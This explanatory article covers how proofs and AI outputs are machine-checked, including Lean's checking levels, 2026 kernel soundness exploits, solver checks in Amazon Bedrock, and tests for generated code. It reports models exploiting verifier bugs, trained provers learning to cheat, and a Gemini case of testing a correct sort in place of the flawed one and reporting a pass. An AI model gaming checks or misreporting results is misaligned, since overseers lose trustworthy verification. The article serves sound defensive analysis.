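Hindustan Times reports a still larger proof in *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he had found, with Claude, a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He published about 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional proof, and said that a printed version would be too long for anyone to check. The next day, Lean FRO said that it had run the code through Lean's checker and had "full confidence" in the proof. How far such confidence is justified depends on which checks someone has run.

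### Lean's four levels of checking

*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, recommends four checks of increasing strength. The weaker checks are enough for proofs by an honest author, who may make mistakes but doesn't try to circumvent the system. Proofs by a malicious author need the strongest, and the manual treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

Two blue check marks appear beside a theorem in the editor when Lean's kernel has accepted a proof of it based on the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. This rules out an unfinished proof of that theorem and errors caused by unintentional bugs in tactics.

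The check marks don't cover everything the theorem relies on. Lean's keyword `sorry` stands in for a missing proof so that people can work on the parts of an argument in any order. If the proof of `swap` used a helper lemma whose proof was only `sorry`, the check marks would still appear beside `swap`.

The command `#print axioms swap` lists every axiom that the theorem and its helpers depend on. A missing proof, such as the unfinished lemma's, appears as an axiom called `sorryAx`. The list also includes any axioms the author added. Lean's three standard axioms are harmless.

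Proofs that use native evaluation depend on a further kind of axiom. In native evaluation, Lean compiles a calculation to machine code, runs it and accepts the result, which is much faster than calculating inside the kernel. However, the trusted base then includes the compiler and every hand-optimized replacement for a library function.

**Replaying the proof.** Lean lets authors write metaprograms, which are programs that run while Lean processes a file. Mathematicians use them to define notation and new tactics. But a metaprogram can add a theorem to Lean's records without the kernel checking it. The tool lean4checker catches this by reading the theorems and proofs stored in the compiled files and passing them through the kernel again.

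The replay comes too late to stop some attacks, because the project has to be built first, and building it runs the author's metaprograms. A determined attacker can use them to take over the computer, after which no check run on that machine can be trusted. lean4checker also assumes that the compiled files have a valid structure.

**Comparator.** The last check is for cases such as prize competitions, where an author has a strong reason to cheat. Suppose a company offers a prize for a proof of `swap`. It writes a challenge file that contains the statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof, and an entrant submits a solution file that contains the same theorem and a real proof. According to Lean's *Comparator*, the tool's documentation, it then does the following:

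1. It builds both files in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what their code can do to the computer.
2. It exports the results to a plain data format that contains no runnable code.
3. It compares the two statements, including every definition that they use. An entrant who had quietly redefined ∧ to make the theorem easier would fail here.
4. It checks that the proof uses only the axioms that the company permits.
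5. It passes the exported proof through Lean's kernel and, if the user wishes, through an independent kernel called nanoda.

The company must not compile the entrant's file beforehand, because doing so could let the entrant alter the challenge file, and Comparator would then check the proof against the wrong statement.

Comparator alone can't check a challenge that asks the entrant to supply a definition. Suppose the company asks for an answer A, expecting "true" or "false", and a proof that a conjecture is true exactly when A is. An entrant can define A as the conjecture itself and prove that the conjecture is equivalent to itself. Comparator would accept this, so Lean's instructions require an additional reviewer, possibly a person, for every such challenge.

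Even after Comparator accepts a proof, the guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- Lean's logic is consistent.
- At least one of the kernels that checked the proof implements that logic correctly.
- Comparator, its export tool and its sandbox work as intended, as do the operating system and the hardware.
- The files that the challenge imports are trustworthy, and nobody compiled a hostile file before the check.
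- The formal statement means what people think it means.

An attacker can try to break any of these assumptions except the first, which is a fact about mathematics. In 2026, most known attacks targeted the kernels.

### How Lean's checks failed in 2026

Lean's soundness record had been good. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that nobody found a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, throughout its release history. Lean's designers had aimed for a simpler kernel than Rocq's, where complicated interactions between features had periodically caused soundness bugs. The contrast still seemed to hold in March 2026, when a search with Claude Opus 4.6 found seven proofs of False in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel.

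#### Malformed data

Problems had already appeared in the tools around the kernel. In January, *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026) presented a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that passed both lean4checker and SafeVerify, a community tool that compares a submitted proof with a trusted statement. The proof contained a number with a corrupted representation in memory, which Lean's ordinary rules could never produce, and the kernel's fast arithmetic gave contradictory results for that number.

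Comparator rejected the same proof because it exports proofs as text and reads them back, which turned the corrupted number into an ordinary one and removed the contradiction. SafeVerify loads compiled files directly into memory, which preserved the corruption. SafeVerify's developer released a fix within six hours. Henrik Böving, who works on Comparator, argued that similar attacks would remain possible against any checker that loads compiled files, and that the only consistent defense is not to load them.

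Hanson pointed out that someone could have used the trick to claim bounties on a website that paid for proofs. The site used play money at the time because its creator wasn't confident that the checks were robust.

#### Bugs in the kernel

Patrick Hulin found the first kernel bug of July with the help of the model GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel failed to reject certain definitions that contained undefined variables, and a malicious metaprogram could use such a definition to prove False. According to the Lean Language Reference's release notes of 22 July, *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Comparator was safe from this bug, and a metaprogram running alongside the kernel already has more direct ways to cheat.

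The next bug was more serious. The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean, written with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted it, and the printed list of axioms contained nothing suspicious.

Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan traced the result to a kernel bug and reduced it to a short proof of False. De Moura's post-mortem, which the forum user skybrian excerpted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, explains that the kernel never type-checked certain arguments in some definitions of nested types. Lean's usual front end would have caught the error, but a metaprogram could bypass the front end. The developers pushed a fix one hour after Gopinathan reported the bug.

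Comparator didn't catch this bug, because the export preserved the malformed definition and passed it to the same faulty kernel. A week-old version of the nanoda kernel also accepted the disproof. It checked the arguments Lean had missed, but it had an unrelated bug, which the developers had fixed a week earlier after another user reported it. The disproof exploited both bugs. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda.

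Brossard's security advisory *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (2026) quotes de Moura's prediction: "This is going to keep happening." Brossard also noted on 2 August that the Lean project had no published security policy and had not enabled private vulnerability reporting on GitHub. Later that month, VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026) added the bug to the public catalog of software vulnerabilities, with a severity of 6.8 out of 10.

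De Moura's prediction came true within weeks. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), the release notes of 10 August, lists another soundness bug that affected Comparator. Fixes for three more routes to a proof of False followed on 21 August. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found these three with the company's internal models and reported them. They are the last three rows of the table below, which draws on *Lean 4.33.0* and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026).

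| Flaw in the official kernel | Release with the fix | A check that still worked |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined variables in some definitions | 4.32.1, 22 July | Comparator |
| Unchecked arguments in nested types | 4.32.2, 28 July | nanoda, in its latest version |
| Failure to recognize some propositions as such | 4.33.0, 10 August | nanoda |
| Equality checks that depended on earlier ones | 4.33.1, 21 August | nanoda |
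| Faulty test of whether something is a proposition | 4.33.1, 21 August | lean4lean, as Lean's developers believe |
| Overflow in a counter that manages memory | 4.33.1, 21 August | Kernels not built on Lean's runtime, such as nanoda |

The last row shows that the trusted base includes the software that manages Lean's memory, which is where the flaw was. An attacker needed a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory to exploit it. The same release required a newer version of GMP, because older versions had bugs that could make Lean's arithmetic wrong in rare cases. Some official Linux releases of Lean had included one of those older versions.

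Exploiting any of the flaws in the table required a deliberately constructed proof, so they give little reason to doubt proofs that mathematicians wrote in good faith. They matter more for AI provers, because a model optimized to get proofs accepted may find such a flaw by trial and error, without studying the kernel as a person trying to cheat would have to.

#### Native evaluation

In September, Trail of Bits described a way to derive a contradiction in Lean without breaking the kernel's rules. In an extreme case, the compiled version of a function that extracts part of a text gave a different result from the function's logical definition. A proof could combine the two results to show that an empty text equals a nonempty one. Trail of Bits used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, and Lean displayed check marks for the proof.

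Printing the axioms exposed the trick because the list included one for native evaluation. Comparator would also reject such a proof unless the user had permitted that axiom. The Lean team merged a fix for a related memory problem about three hours after the report and removed the mismatch five days after it.

### Fixes, independent kernels and verified kernels

Fast fixes to the kernel protect future checks but don't undo past acceptances, so Brossard advises anyone who relies on Lean for security to recheck existing proofs with a corrected kernel. A company can store proofs as certificates and, after a kernel bug is fixed, recheck its whole archive without running the model again. But the recheck comes too late if the company has already paid a prize or released software because of a false proof.

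Independent kernels offer protection against bugs that nobody has found yet. The main one is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. A second kernel adds a lot of protection against honest mistakes if its errors are independent of the first one's, but an attacker can build a single proof that both wrongly accept. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that the July bug made this easier, because a proof could use the part that Lean's kernel ignored to exploit a flaw in another checker.

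An attacker still needs a bug in every kernel at the same time, so each additional kernel makes the attack harder. The protection also depends on running current versions. The Collatz disproof would have failed if the person checking it had updated nanoda that week.

The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site, tests kernels on valid and invalid proofs. Its page *Checker "sonanoda"* gives results for an experimental variant of nanoda that skips some comparisons to save time. The variant accepted 100 of 102 valid proofs and rejected all 49 invalid ones, for a false reject rate of about 2% and a false accept rate of zero. These results don't establish that it would reject new kinds of attack.

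Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* notes that the site records any failure of nanoda as a rejection, so a crash on an invalid proof counts as a correct result. This is reasonable for a verifier used to block invalid proofs, since a crash also blocks them. But a crash gives less assurance than a deliberate rejection that the kernel would recognize a related flaw.

Another approach is to prove that a kernel is correct. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) describes a checker for Lean written in Lean and proves that parts of it follow Lean's rules. The work has uncovered one soundness bug. A POPL talk abstract, *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (2026), calls Lean4Lean the first complete checker for Lean 4 other than the official one.

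lean4lean is only partly verified, and it had the July bug too, because its author had copied the official kernel's treatment of type definitions and had not yet verified that portion. The rules of Lean's logic also need justification. Carneiro gave a mathematical argument for their consistency in 2019, but according to POPL nobody has formalized the proof of soundness. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Lean can't prove its own consistency without further assumptions, so even users of a verified kernel have to trust some assumptions.

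Candle, a proof assistant that Kumar helped write and his company uses, has a verified kernel. Candle's logic is simpler than Lean's, which makes verification easier, but Candle can't check Lean proofs directly. Joachim Breitner of Lean FRO has taken a step toward combining a simpler logic with the ability to check Lean proofs. His tool, lean-inductive-models, translates Lean's complicated type definitions into simpler ones for checking. It caught both exploits that an OpenAI agent built from the equality bug.

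Developers of other proof assistants have been careful not to claim that theirs are better. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a reply to the Collatz episode by one of Isabelle's developers, acknowledges that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too and that another could turn up at any time.

### The wager on a false proof

In September 2026, a formal-methods researcher and a programmer who writes Lean metaprograms bet $256 on whether a false proof would soon get past the experts. The researcher wins if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that meets these conditions:

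- It passes Comparator.
- At least two experienced Lean programmers examine and discuss it on Lean's forum.
- It turns out to be flawed, either because it exploits a bug or because its statement is subtly wrong.
- The experts need at least 48 hours to find the flaw.

Both expect more soundness bugs and expect AI models to exploit them, but they disagree about how long a false proof could survive once experts began to look.

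The researcher bases his case on incentives. Lean is attractive for training AI models because it grades proofs automatically, and companies are spending heavily on such training. Models trained this way regularly learn to cheat, and he expects that as they improve, their cheating will become subtle enough to pass a first inspection by experts. He also draws on his work in computer security, where attackers have exploited even the physical behavior of memory chips.

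The programmer replies that an exploit has to look normal under every check, and experts can choose new checks after they see it. For example, the malformed definition in the Collatz disproof caused an error as soon as anyone wrote it out as ordinary Lean code, and Lean's interactive viewer also failed to display it. Comparator also helps because it reduces any proof to an inert data file, which experts can load into a fresh copy of Lean and test repeatedly without running the attacker's code.

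His argument is strongest for short proofs. He concedes that a small exploit could hide in a very large proof, and the proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann Hypothesis run to millions of lines. Nobody can read proofs that long, so the experts would depend on automated searches for suspicious definitions. These searches work well for tricks that resemble known ones.

The Collatz disproof doesn't settle the question. Gopinathan's report came three days after the disproof was published, but the bet also requires that experts examine the proof and still need 48 hours. A disproof of such a famous conjecture invites immediate suspicion, so a false proof of a plausible, less famous result would be a harder test.

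The researcher can also win without any bug in Lean, since a subtly wrong statement counts. The programmer admits that his analysis barely covers this route. Independent kernels and safer sandboxes don't help, because every checker would correctly accept the proof of the wrong statement.

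## Checking an answer against written rules with a logic solver

Someone has to find a proof before a proof assistant can check it. For rules like the shop's refund policy, a logic solver can usually find the proof itself, in well under a second.

A solver decides whether a set of formulas is satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of values to the variables makes them all true. SAT solvers handle variables that are either true or false. SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers also handle numbers and other types of data, so they can handle the refund rule's count of days. Leonardo de Moura and Nikolaj Bjørner introduced Z3, a widely used SMT solver, in 2008.

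### Proving a claim by ruling out counterexamples

A claim follows from rules and facts if it is true in every situation that they allow. A counterexample is a situation in which the rules and facts hold but the claim is false. To look for one, add the negation of the claim to the rules and facts and ask the solver whether they can all be true together. If Γ stands for the rules and facts and c for the claim, then

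Γ entails c exactly when Γ ∧ ¬c is unsatisfiable.

A second query replaces ¬c with c. If Γ ∧ c is unsatisfiable, the rules and facts refute the claim.

The refund rule is R ⇔ (d ≤ 30 ∧ u) ∨ f, where R means that a refund is due, d is the number of days since purchase, u means unopened and f means defective. Suppose a customer writes on day 40 about an unopened kettle, and the model promises a refund. Because 40 is more than 30, the rule reduces to R ⇔ f. The solver can make R false by setting f to false, or true by setting f to true, so it neither proves nor refutes the promise. Whether a refund is due depends on whether the kettle is defective, so the shop should ask the customer.

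If the customer says the kettle works, f is false, so R is false and the promise is refuted. On day 20, (20 ≤ 30 ∧ true) is true, so R is true whatever the value of f, and the promise is proved without asking about defects.

| Facts | Can "no refund is due" be true? | Can "a refund is due" be true? | Promise of a refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 40, unopened | Yes, if it works | Yes, if it is defective | Neither proved nor refuted |
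| Day 40, unopened, not defective | Yes | No | Refuted |
| Day 20, unopened | No | Yes | Proved |

A verifier that checked only whether the promise was consistent with the rules would accept it in the first row, because nothing contradicts it. To accept only promises that the policy supports, the verifier has to run the query with the negation.

### How a solver reaches its verdict

Most SMT solvers read SMT-LIB, a standard language that puts each operator before the things it applies to. The query for day 20 is:

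```
(declare-const d Int)
(declare-const u Bool)
(declare-const f Bool)
(declare-const R Bool)
(assert (= R (or (and (<= d 30) u) f)))
(assert (= d 20))
(assert u)
(assert (not R))
(check-sat)
```

A solver can settle it as follows:

1. It temporarily treats the comparison d ≤ 30 as a single true-or-false variable, p.
2. R is false, so both sides of the "or" must be false. In particular, p and u can't both be true.
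3. Since u is true, p must be false, which means d > 30.
4. A separate routine for arithmetic finds that d > 30 contradicts d = 20.
5. Every step was forced, so there is nothing else to try, and the solver returns `unsat`.

In larger problems, the solver runs out of forced steps. It then guesses a value for one variable and follows the consequences. If it reaches a contradiction, it backs up and records the combination of values that caused it, so that it never tries that combination again. Twenty yes-or-no conditions allow more than a million combinations, but these records usually let the solver skip nearly all of them.

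Some formulas still take too long. For others, such as those that multiply unknown whole numbers together, no method works in every case. The solver then returns `unknown` or runs out of time. In the day-40 case, by contrast, the solver answered both queries and only a fact about the kettle was missing. A program that treated every result other than `sat` as a proof would wrongly accept claims when the solver timed out. In Sequent-Prover, Ganguly and colleagues put `unknown`, timeouts and malformed formulas in a separate category for results that don't settle the claim.

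### Rules that contradict each other

Anything follows from a contradiction, so the verifier has to check that the rules and facts are consistent together before it accepts an `unsat` result. Some conflicts appear only when the facts of a particular case are added to the rules.

Suppose the shop adds a rule that sale items get no refund. If s means "bought in a sale", the rule is s ⇒ ¬R. The two rules are consistent, since any full-price purchase can satisfy both. They conflict only when a sale item also qualifies for a refund, for example because it is defective.

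The conflict can also cause an error without producing a contradiction. Suppose a customer wants to return an unopened sale kettle on day 40 and doesn't mention a defect. The sale rule makes R false, and the refund rule then makes f false. The solver refutes the refund and also concludes that the kettle works, although the input didn't include that. The consistency check passes, and the conflict appears only if the customer mentions a defect. The shop can find such conflicts in advance by testing the rules on combinations of conditions, including a defective sale item.

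### Certificates and second solvers

The certificate for a satisfiable formula is the satisfying assignment. For the day-40 kettle, anyone can put f = false and R = false into the rule and see that it holds. The certificate for an unsatisfiable formula is a refutation proof, a list of steps that ends in a contradiction, like steps 2 to 4 above. A small program can check each step without trusting the solver. A proved claim always depends on an `unsat` verdict, so its certificate must be a refutation proof.

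Many solvers can also return an unsat core, a subset of the formulas that is contradictory on its own. For day 20, the core consists of the refund rule, d = 20, u and ¬R. If the policy had a hundred other rules, the core would show that none of them was needed for the contradiction. The core explains the verdict well, but it isn't a proof, because confirming it requires solving the smaller problem again.

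When a solver supplies no proof, a second solver can repeat the query. Zhang, Mao and colleagues did this in September 2026 in *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*. They had used Z3 to check whether each step in a language model's logical argument followed from the statements it cited. They then rechecked 31,588 steps with the solvers cvc5 and veriT and the proof assistant Isabelle. With Isabelle, they counted a step as valid only if the kernel accepted a proof, and as invalid only if the search found a counterexample.

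| Checker | Step follows | Step doesn't follow | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z3 | 18,734 | 12,200 | 0 |
| cvc5 | 18,734 | 12,200 | 0 |
| veriT | 18,734 | 10,960 | 1,240 |
| Isabelle | 18,734 | 12,198 | 2 |

No two checkers gave contradictory results. The 1,240 steps that veriT left undecided all contained a quantifier ("all" or "some"). The table omits 654 steps that none of the checkers could process, mostly because the formula was malformed.

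This is good evidence that Z3's verdicts on these formulas were right. However, the formulas were simple enough that no SMT solver reached the five-second limit, so the agreement is weaker evidence about hard problems. The checkers also shared the software that read the models' formulas, so if it had misread one, all four could have returned the same verdict on the wrong formula.

### From research systems to Sequent-Prover

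Three systems from 2023, Logic-LM, LINC and SatLM, established the practice of having a language model translate a problem and a solver work out the answer. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how they differ. Logic-LM supports several formal languages and revises its own translations, while SatLM writes constraints for an SMT solver. LINC translates each problem several times into first-order logic and takes a majority vote on the results.

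Sequent-Prover, from October 2026, trains models to use a solver well. A model writes an SMT-LIB program, runs it in Z3, reads the result, and can revise the program several times before answering. Ganguly and colleagues sampled many attempts by a teacher model and kept those that reached the right answer with a program that ran, represented the problem and wasn't trivial. They trained other models to imitate these attempts, and then to prefer them over attempts that failed or had weak formal support.

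They tested the models on 7,254 problems from 37 benchmarks, with four attempts at each problem. For the smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, training raised the accuracy of a single attempt from 85.6% to 97.0%. The share of problems it got right on all four attempts rose from 64.1% to 91.7%. This consistency matters in service because two customers with the same question should get the same answer. Even before training, the model got 97.0% of the problems right at least once in four attempts, so training mainly made it more consistent. The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, had less room to improve. The share it got right on all four attempts rose from 97.7% to 98.6%.

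These scores measure how often final answers match an answer key, and a model can reach the right answer through a wrong formula. The model also writes new rules, facts and a claim for each problem, so nobody can review the rules before the solver uses them. A company with a fixed policy can avoid this by formalizing the policy once.

### Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a verifier built this way. Automated Reasoning checks is part of Bedrock, its service for building applications on language models. An and colleagues, who built the product, describe how it works:

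1. A language model reads a policy document in sections and turns each into variables and SMT-LIB rules. The system then merges variables that appear to mean the same thing.
2. Software flags unused variables and contradictory rules and generates test cases. Experts on the policy can review the rules in structured English and correct them.
3. When a chatbot answers a question, several language models (three in the paper's tests) each translate the exchange into premises and claims.
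4. A solver compares the translations. The confidence score of a translation is the share of the models' translations that support it.
5. If the score reaches a threshold, the solver tests the claim against the policy. The paper's default threshold requires all three translations to agree.

The translation step depends heavily on how the policy describes its variables. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives the example of an employee who asks about parental leave and mentions two years of service, while the policy counts service in months. If the variable's description is only "How long the employee has worked", the translators may not convert two years into 24 months.

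The check produces one or more findings. The refund policy, with an added rule that d can't be negative, would produce findings like these:

| Finding | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The claim follows from the policy and premises | A refund is due for an unopened item on day 20 |
| Invalid | The policy and premises refute the claim | A refund is due for an unopened, working item on day 40 |
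| Satisfiable | The claim may be true or false | A refund is due for an unopened item on day 40 |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the policy or each other | The request came before the purchase |
| Translation ambiguous | The translations disagree | "I got it 28 days ago" could refer to purchase or delivery |
| No translations | The text doesn't fit the policy's variables | "Sorry the kettle didn't suit you" |
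| Too complex | The text or the logic exceeds the processing limits | A very long reply with hundreds of linked claims |

The test for Impossible comes before the tests for Valid and Invalid, so contradictory premises can't prove a claim. An and colleagues found such a contradiction in a policy extracted from Ryanair's refund terms. One rule denied refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, while another granted refunds to passengers denied boarding. The airline's document listed the second case as an exception to the first, but the extraction missed this.

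A park admission example shows what a solver can add to a model's own reasoning. In the low season, admission costs $37.50. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and everyone pays 10% tax. Visitors can also pay up to half the price with credits, which cost 60 cents per dollar of value, but using credits limits the discount to 25%. A senior with $35.40 asks a chatbot whether that is enough, and it answers no.

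The solver found a cheaper way to pay by using credits. With the 25% discount, the price before tax is about $38.13. The visitor buys $15 of credit for $9 and pays the remaining $23.13 in cash, for a total of about $35.34 with tax. Without credits, the price is $35.75, so the answer looks right if credits are ignored. Two Claude models from 2025 accepted it because they assumed that the smaller discount would make credits more expensive.

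The finding was Satisfiable, but the answer "no" was wrong because the visitor had asked whether any way of paying would work. The formalization treated the number of credits as a missing fact instead of the visitor's choice, so the solver could make the claim true by setting that number to zero.

AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* lists other limits. The service supports only US English and checks only complete replies, and exponents or irrational numbers can cause timeouts. It doesn't detect attempts to manipulate the model through its input. It also returns findings without blocking replies, so the customer's application has to decide what to do with a bad one.

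### What "up to 99% accuracy" measures

When AWS released the product in August 2025, it advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". The announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), doesn't define accuracy or name a dataset. The closest published figure comes from an earlier version of the company's research paper, dated November 2025, in which Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) reported "soundness" above 99%. The advertised figure probably refers to the same kind of measurement, but AWS doesn't say so.

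A sound verifier, in the usual sense, never accepts a wrong answer. The paper instead defines soundness as a rate:

soundness = 1 − (wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers checked)

Because the denominator includes right answers, the score depends on how often the chatbot is right. If only one answer in 100 is wrong, a verifier that accepts everything scores 99%, while one that rejects everything always scores 100%. An and colleagues chose this measure because companies that handle thousands of conversations a day want to know how often a request will receive a wrong approval. They acknowledge that it rewards abstention, so they also report the share of right answers accepted.

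The test data came from ConditionalQA, a set of questions about documents, where many of the answers hold only under certain conditions. The researchers created wrong or incomplete answers by removing conditions, reversing claims or combining contradictory conditions. They also included questions that the documents don't answer. The final set had 377 answers that should pass and 186 that should fail. They tested each answer three times, which gave 1,689 decisions. The modified dataset isn't public, and nobody had reviewed the extracted policies.

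The product accepted 10 of the 558 answers that should have failed, a false accept rate of 1.8%. Those 10 errors are 0.6% of all 1,689 decisions, which gives the soundness score of 99.4%. But it accepted only 169 of the 1,131 answers that should have passed, a false reject rate of about 85%. Its accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%.

The table gives AWS's results for the product and some alternatives. SelfCheckGPT compares several answers from the same model and looks for inconsistencies.

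| Method | "Soundness" | False accept rate | False reject rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product, three translations agree | 99.4% | 1.8% | 85.1% | 42.4% |
| Product, one translation | 98.4% | 4.8% | 72.0% | 50.2% |
| Three language-model judges agree | 98.2% | 5.4% | 67.6% | 52.9% |
| LINC | 99.9% | 0.2% | 93.4% | 37.4% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 93.0% | 21.1% | 13.7% | 83.8% |

LINC's false accept rate is low partly because it couldn't formalize 696 of the 1,689 cases. SelfCheckGPT had by far the best accuracy in the table but accepted about one wrong answer in five.

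Requiring three translations to agree reduced false accepts from 27 to 10. If each translation led to a false accept on 4.8% of wrong answers and these errors were independent, all three would fail together on about one wrong answer in 9,000, and the test would probably have had no false accepts. The 10 that remained therefore suggest that the translations share errors. The translators may have misread the same phrase, or the extracted policy they all use may have been wrong.

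If a chatbot is right 90% of the time, the measured rates imply that the product would approve about 136 of every 1,000 answers, and about 134 of those (nearly 99%) would be right. The company would have to revise the other 864 or pass them to a person. These estimates assume that the error rates carry over to real chatbots, but An and colleagues caution that their artificial mistakes may not resemble the ones that language models make. The check also takes 5 to 15 seconds on average.

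Human review of the policy helped in a small test. After reviewers spent several person-hours working on the Ryanair policy, the product accepted 20 of 44 correct statements, up from 11, and none of 18 incorrect ones, down from 2. Only about a third of the test statements were new to the reviewers. Eighteen incorrect statements are also too few to establish a low error rate, because a verifier that accepts 15% of incorrect statements would still reject all 18 about one time in 19.

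We found no tests of the product by anyone outside AWS. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026), a paper on the security of AI-generated code, repeats the 99% figure from AWS's benchmarks.

### The solver's guarantee and the product's

If the solver is correct, every claim marked Valid is guaranteed to follow from the translated policy and premises. But the product's claim is about whether the chatbot's English answer complies with the English policy, and the evidence for that is an error rate measured on one dataset.

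AWS's documentation describes the solver's step as mathematically sound but warns that the translation may contain errors. In its 2025 announcement, AWS doesn't make this distinction and promises "mathematically rigorous guarantees that AI responses adhere to defined business rules". That guarantee holds only if both the policy and the answer are translated correctly.

A Valid finding also doesn't cover anything the translators couldn't express. AWS gives the example of a student who claims the right to submit homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the service may find the claim Valid. It will probably list the fake note as untranslated, but an application that reads only "Valid" would miss that warning.

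AWS recommends saving the supporting rules, along with a scenario in which the claim is true, as "mathematically verifiable proof of validity". The scenario alone does not prove the claim valid, because a claim that is only Satisfiable also has one. An auditor would need to run a solver on the saved rules, the premises and the negated claim to confirm that no counterexample exists.

The shop can bring the product's guarantee closer to the solver's by giving the language models less to translate. It can write the rule by hand, take d from its order records, and ask the customer to tick boxes for "unopened" and "defective". The solver then receives the right formula unless the rule, the database or the customer is wrong. This works for a short policy with a few known facts. The more a policy depends on what customers write in their own words, the more the result depends on the models' translations.

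## Checking generated programs

A program written by a language model may run on millions of inputs that nobody has seen yet, whereas a refund decision concerns one customer. Accepting the program therefore means accepting everything it will ever return. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given nontrivial property. Practical checks therefore cover only some inputs or some properties, or they reject some correct programs.

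Suppose a user asks for a function that sorts a list of whole numbers, and the model writes one that always returns an empty list. An empty list has no entries out of order, so the function satisfies "the output is in order" on every input. Adding the condition "the output is a permutation of the input" rules this function out, because a permutation contains the same entries the same number of times. Together, the two conditions determine the output for every input, but they don't limit how long the function takes to run.

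### What each check covers

| Check | Inputs covered | Properties covered |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing and type checking | All | The code is well formed, and each operation receives the right kind of data |
| Static analysis | All, if the analyzer is sound | A fixed list of faults, such as reading past the end of a list |
| Unit tests | The inputs in the tests | The expected output for each input |
| Property-based tests | A random sample | Any property that a program can test |
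| Bounded model checking | All inputs up to a size limit | Any property that the solver's formulas can express |
| Deductive verification | All inputs that satisfy the precondition | Whatever the postcondition requires |

Another faulty function sorts correctly but drops repeated entries, so [3, 1, 3] becomes [1, 3]. A type checker accepts both this function and the one that returns an empty list, because each returns a list of numbers.

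Static analysis examines code without running it. An analyzer might track the range of values that each variable can take and so show that the program never reads past the end of a list. Because it works with ranges instead of exact values, it sometimes flags safe code. Many other analyzers only search for known patterns of error, so a report without warnings from one of them proves nothing. A function can also return wrong results without containing any fault that either kind of analyzer looks for.

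A unit test runs the program on one input and compares the result with a known answer. For a sorting function, a test that [3, 1, 2] becomes [1, 2, 3] rejects a function that always returns an empty list but passes one that sorts the list and drops repeats.

Property-based testing generates many inputs and checks a stated property of every output, so nobody has to work out the correct outputs in advance. Its chance of finding a bug depends on how it generates the inputs. For example, a list of five random numbers between 1 and a million contains a repeat about once in 100,000 times, so 1,000 such lists have only about a 1% chance of exposing a bug that drops repeats. With single digits, about 70% of the lists contain a repeat.

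The test must also run on the program the model submitted. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, a LessWrong post, describes asking an early version of Gemini to write a property-based test for a deliberately flawed insertion sort. The model wrote a correct version of the sort, ran the test on that instead and reported a pass.

Bounded model checking writes out the program's loops a fixed number of times, turns the result into a formula, and uses a solver to search for an input that breaks the property being checked. With a limit of four entries, one query can cover every list of up to four 32-bit numbers, of which there are more than 10³⁸. This would catch a bug that drops repeated numbers, since a list of two equal numbers triggers it, but would miss a bug that appears only in lists of 1,000 entries.

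Deductive verification removes the size limit by proving that the program meets its specification on every permitted input. *AlgoVeri* (2026) explains that the model must then produce a specification, an implementation and a proof. Verus and Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, leave most of the proof to an SMT solver, while in Lean the model writes the proof.

A more thorough checking method can't make up for a weak specification. If the specification for a sorting function requires only that the output be in order, a verifier can prove a function that always returns an empty list correct for all inputs, even though it would fail a single unit test that checks whether it sorts [3, 1, 2].

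### Wrong programs that pass their tests

HumanEval is a set of 164 short Python problems with tests. Researchers have used it to measure coding ability since 2021. Wrong programs were passing the original tests, so in 2023 the EvalPlus project added many more and called the result HumanEval+.

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write 1,640 programs in Dafny, then converted them to Python. The original tests accepted 1,519 of them, and HumanEval+ accepted 1,270. If HumanEval+ is right about every program, the original tests accepted 249 of the 370 wrong programs, a false accept rate of 67%. Only 16% of the programs accepted by the original tests were wrong, because most of the model's programs were correct. A system that resamples until the tests pass gives wrong programs more chances to be accepted.

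Thin coverage also affects tests from real software projects. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which models change the code of such projects. According to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*, human reviewers flagged tests with low coverage in 9.4% of the tasks, and AI agents flagged them in 4.1%. The gap suggests that reviewers don't easily agree on when coverage is too low.

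### Right programs that fail their tests

SWE-bench Verified, the predecessor of SWE-bench Pro, has 500 tasks. In each, a model receives a description of a problem in a project and changes the code to fix it. The tests that check the change come from the project's own fix, so they may depend on details that the description omits.

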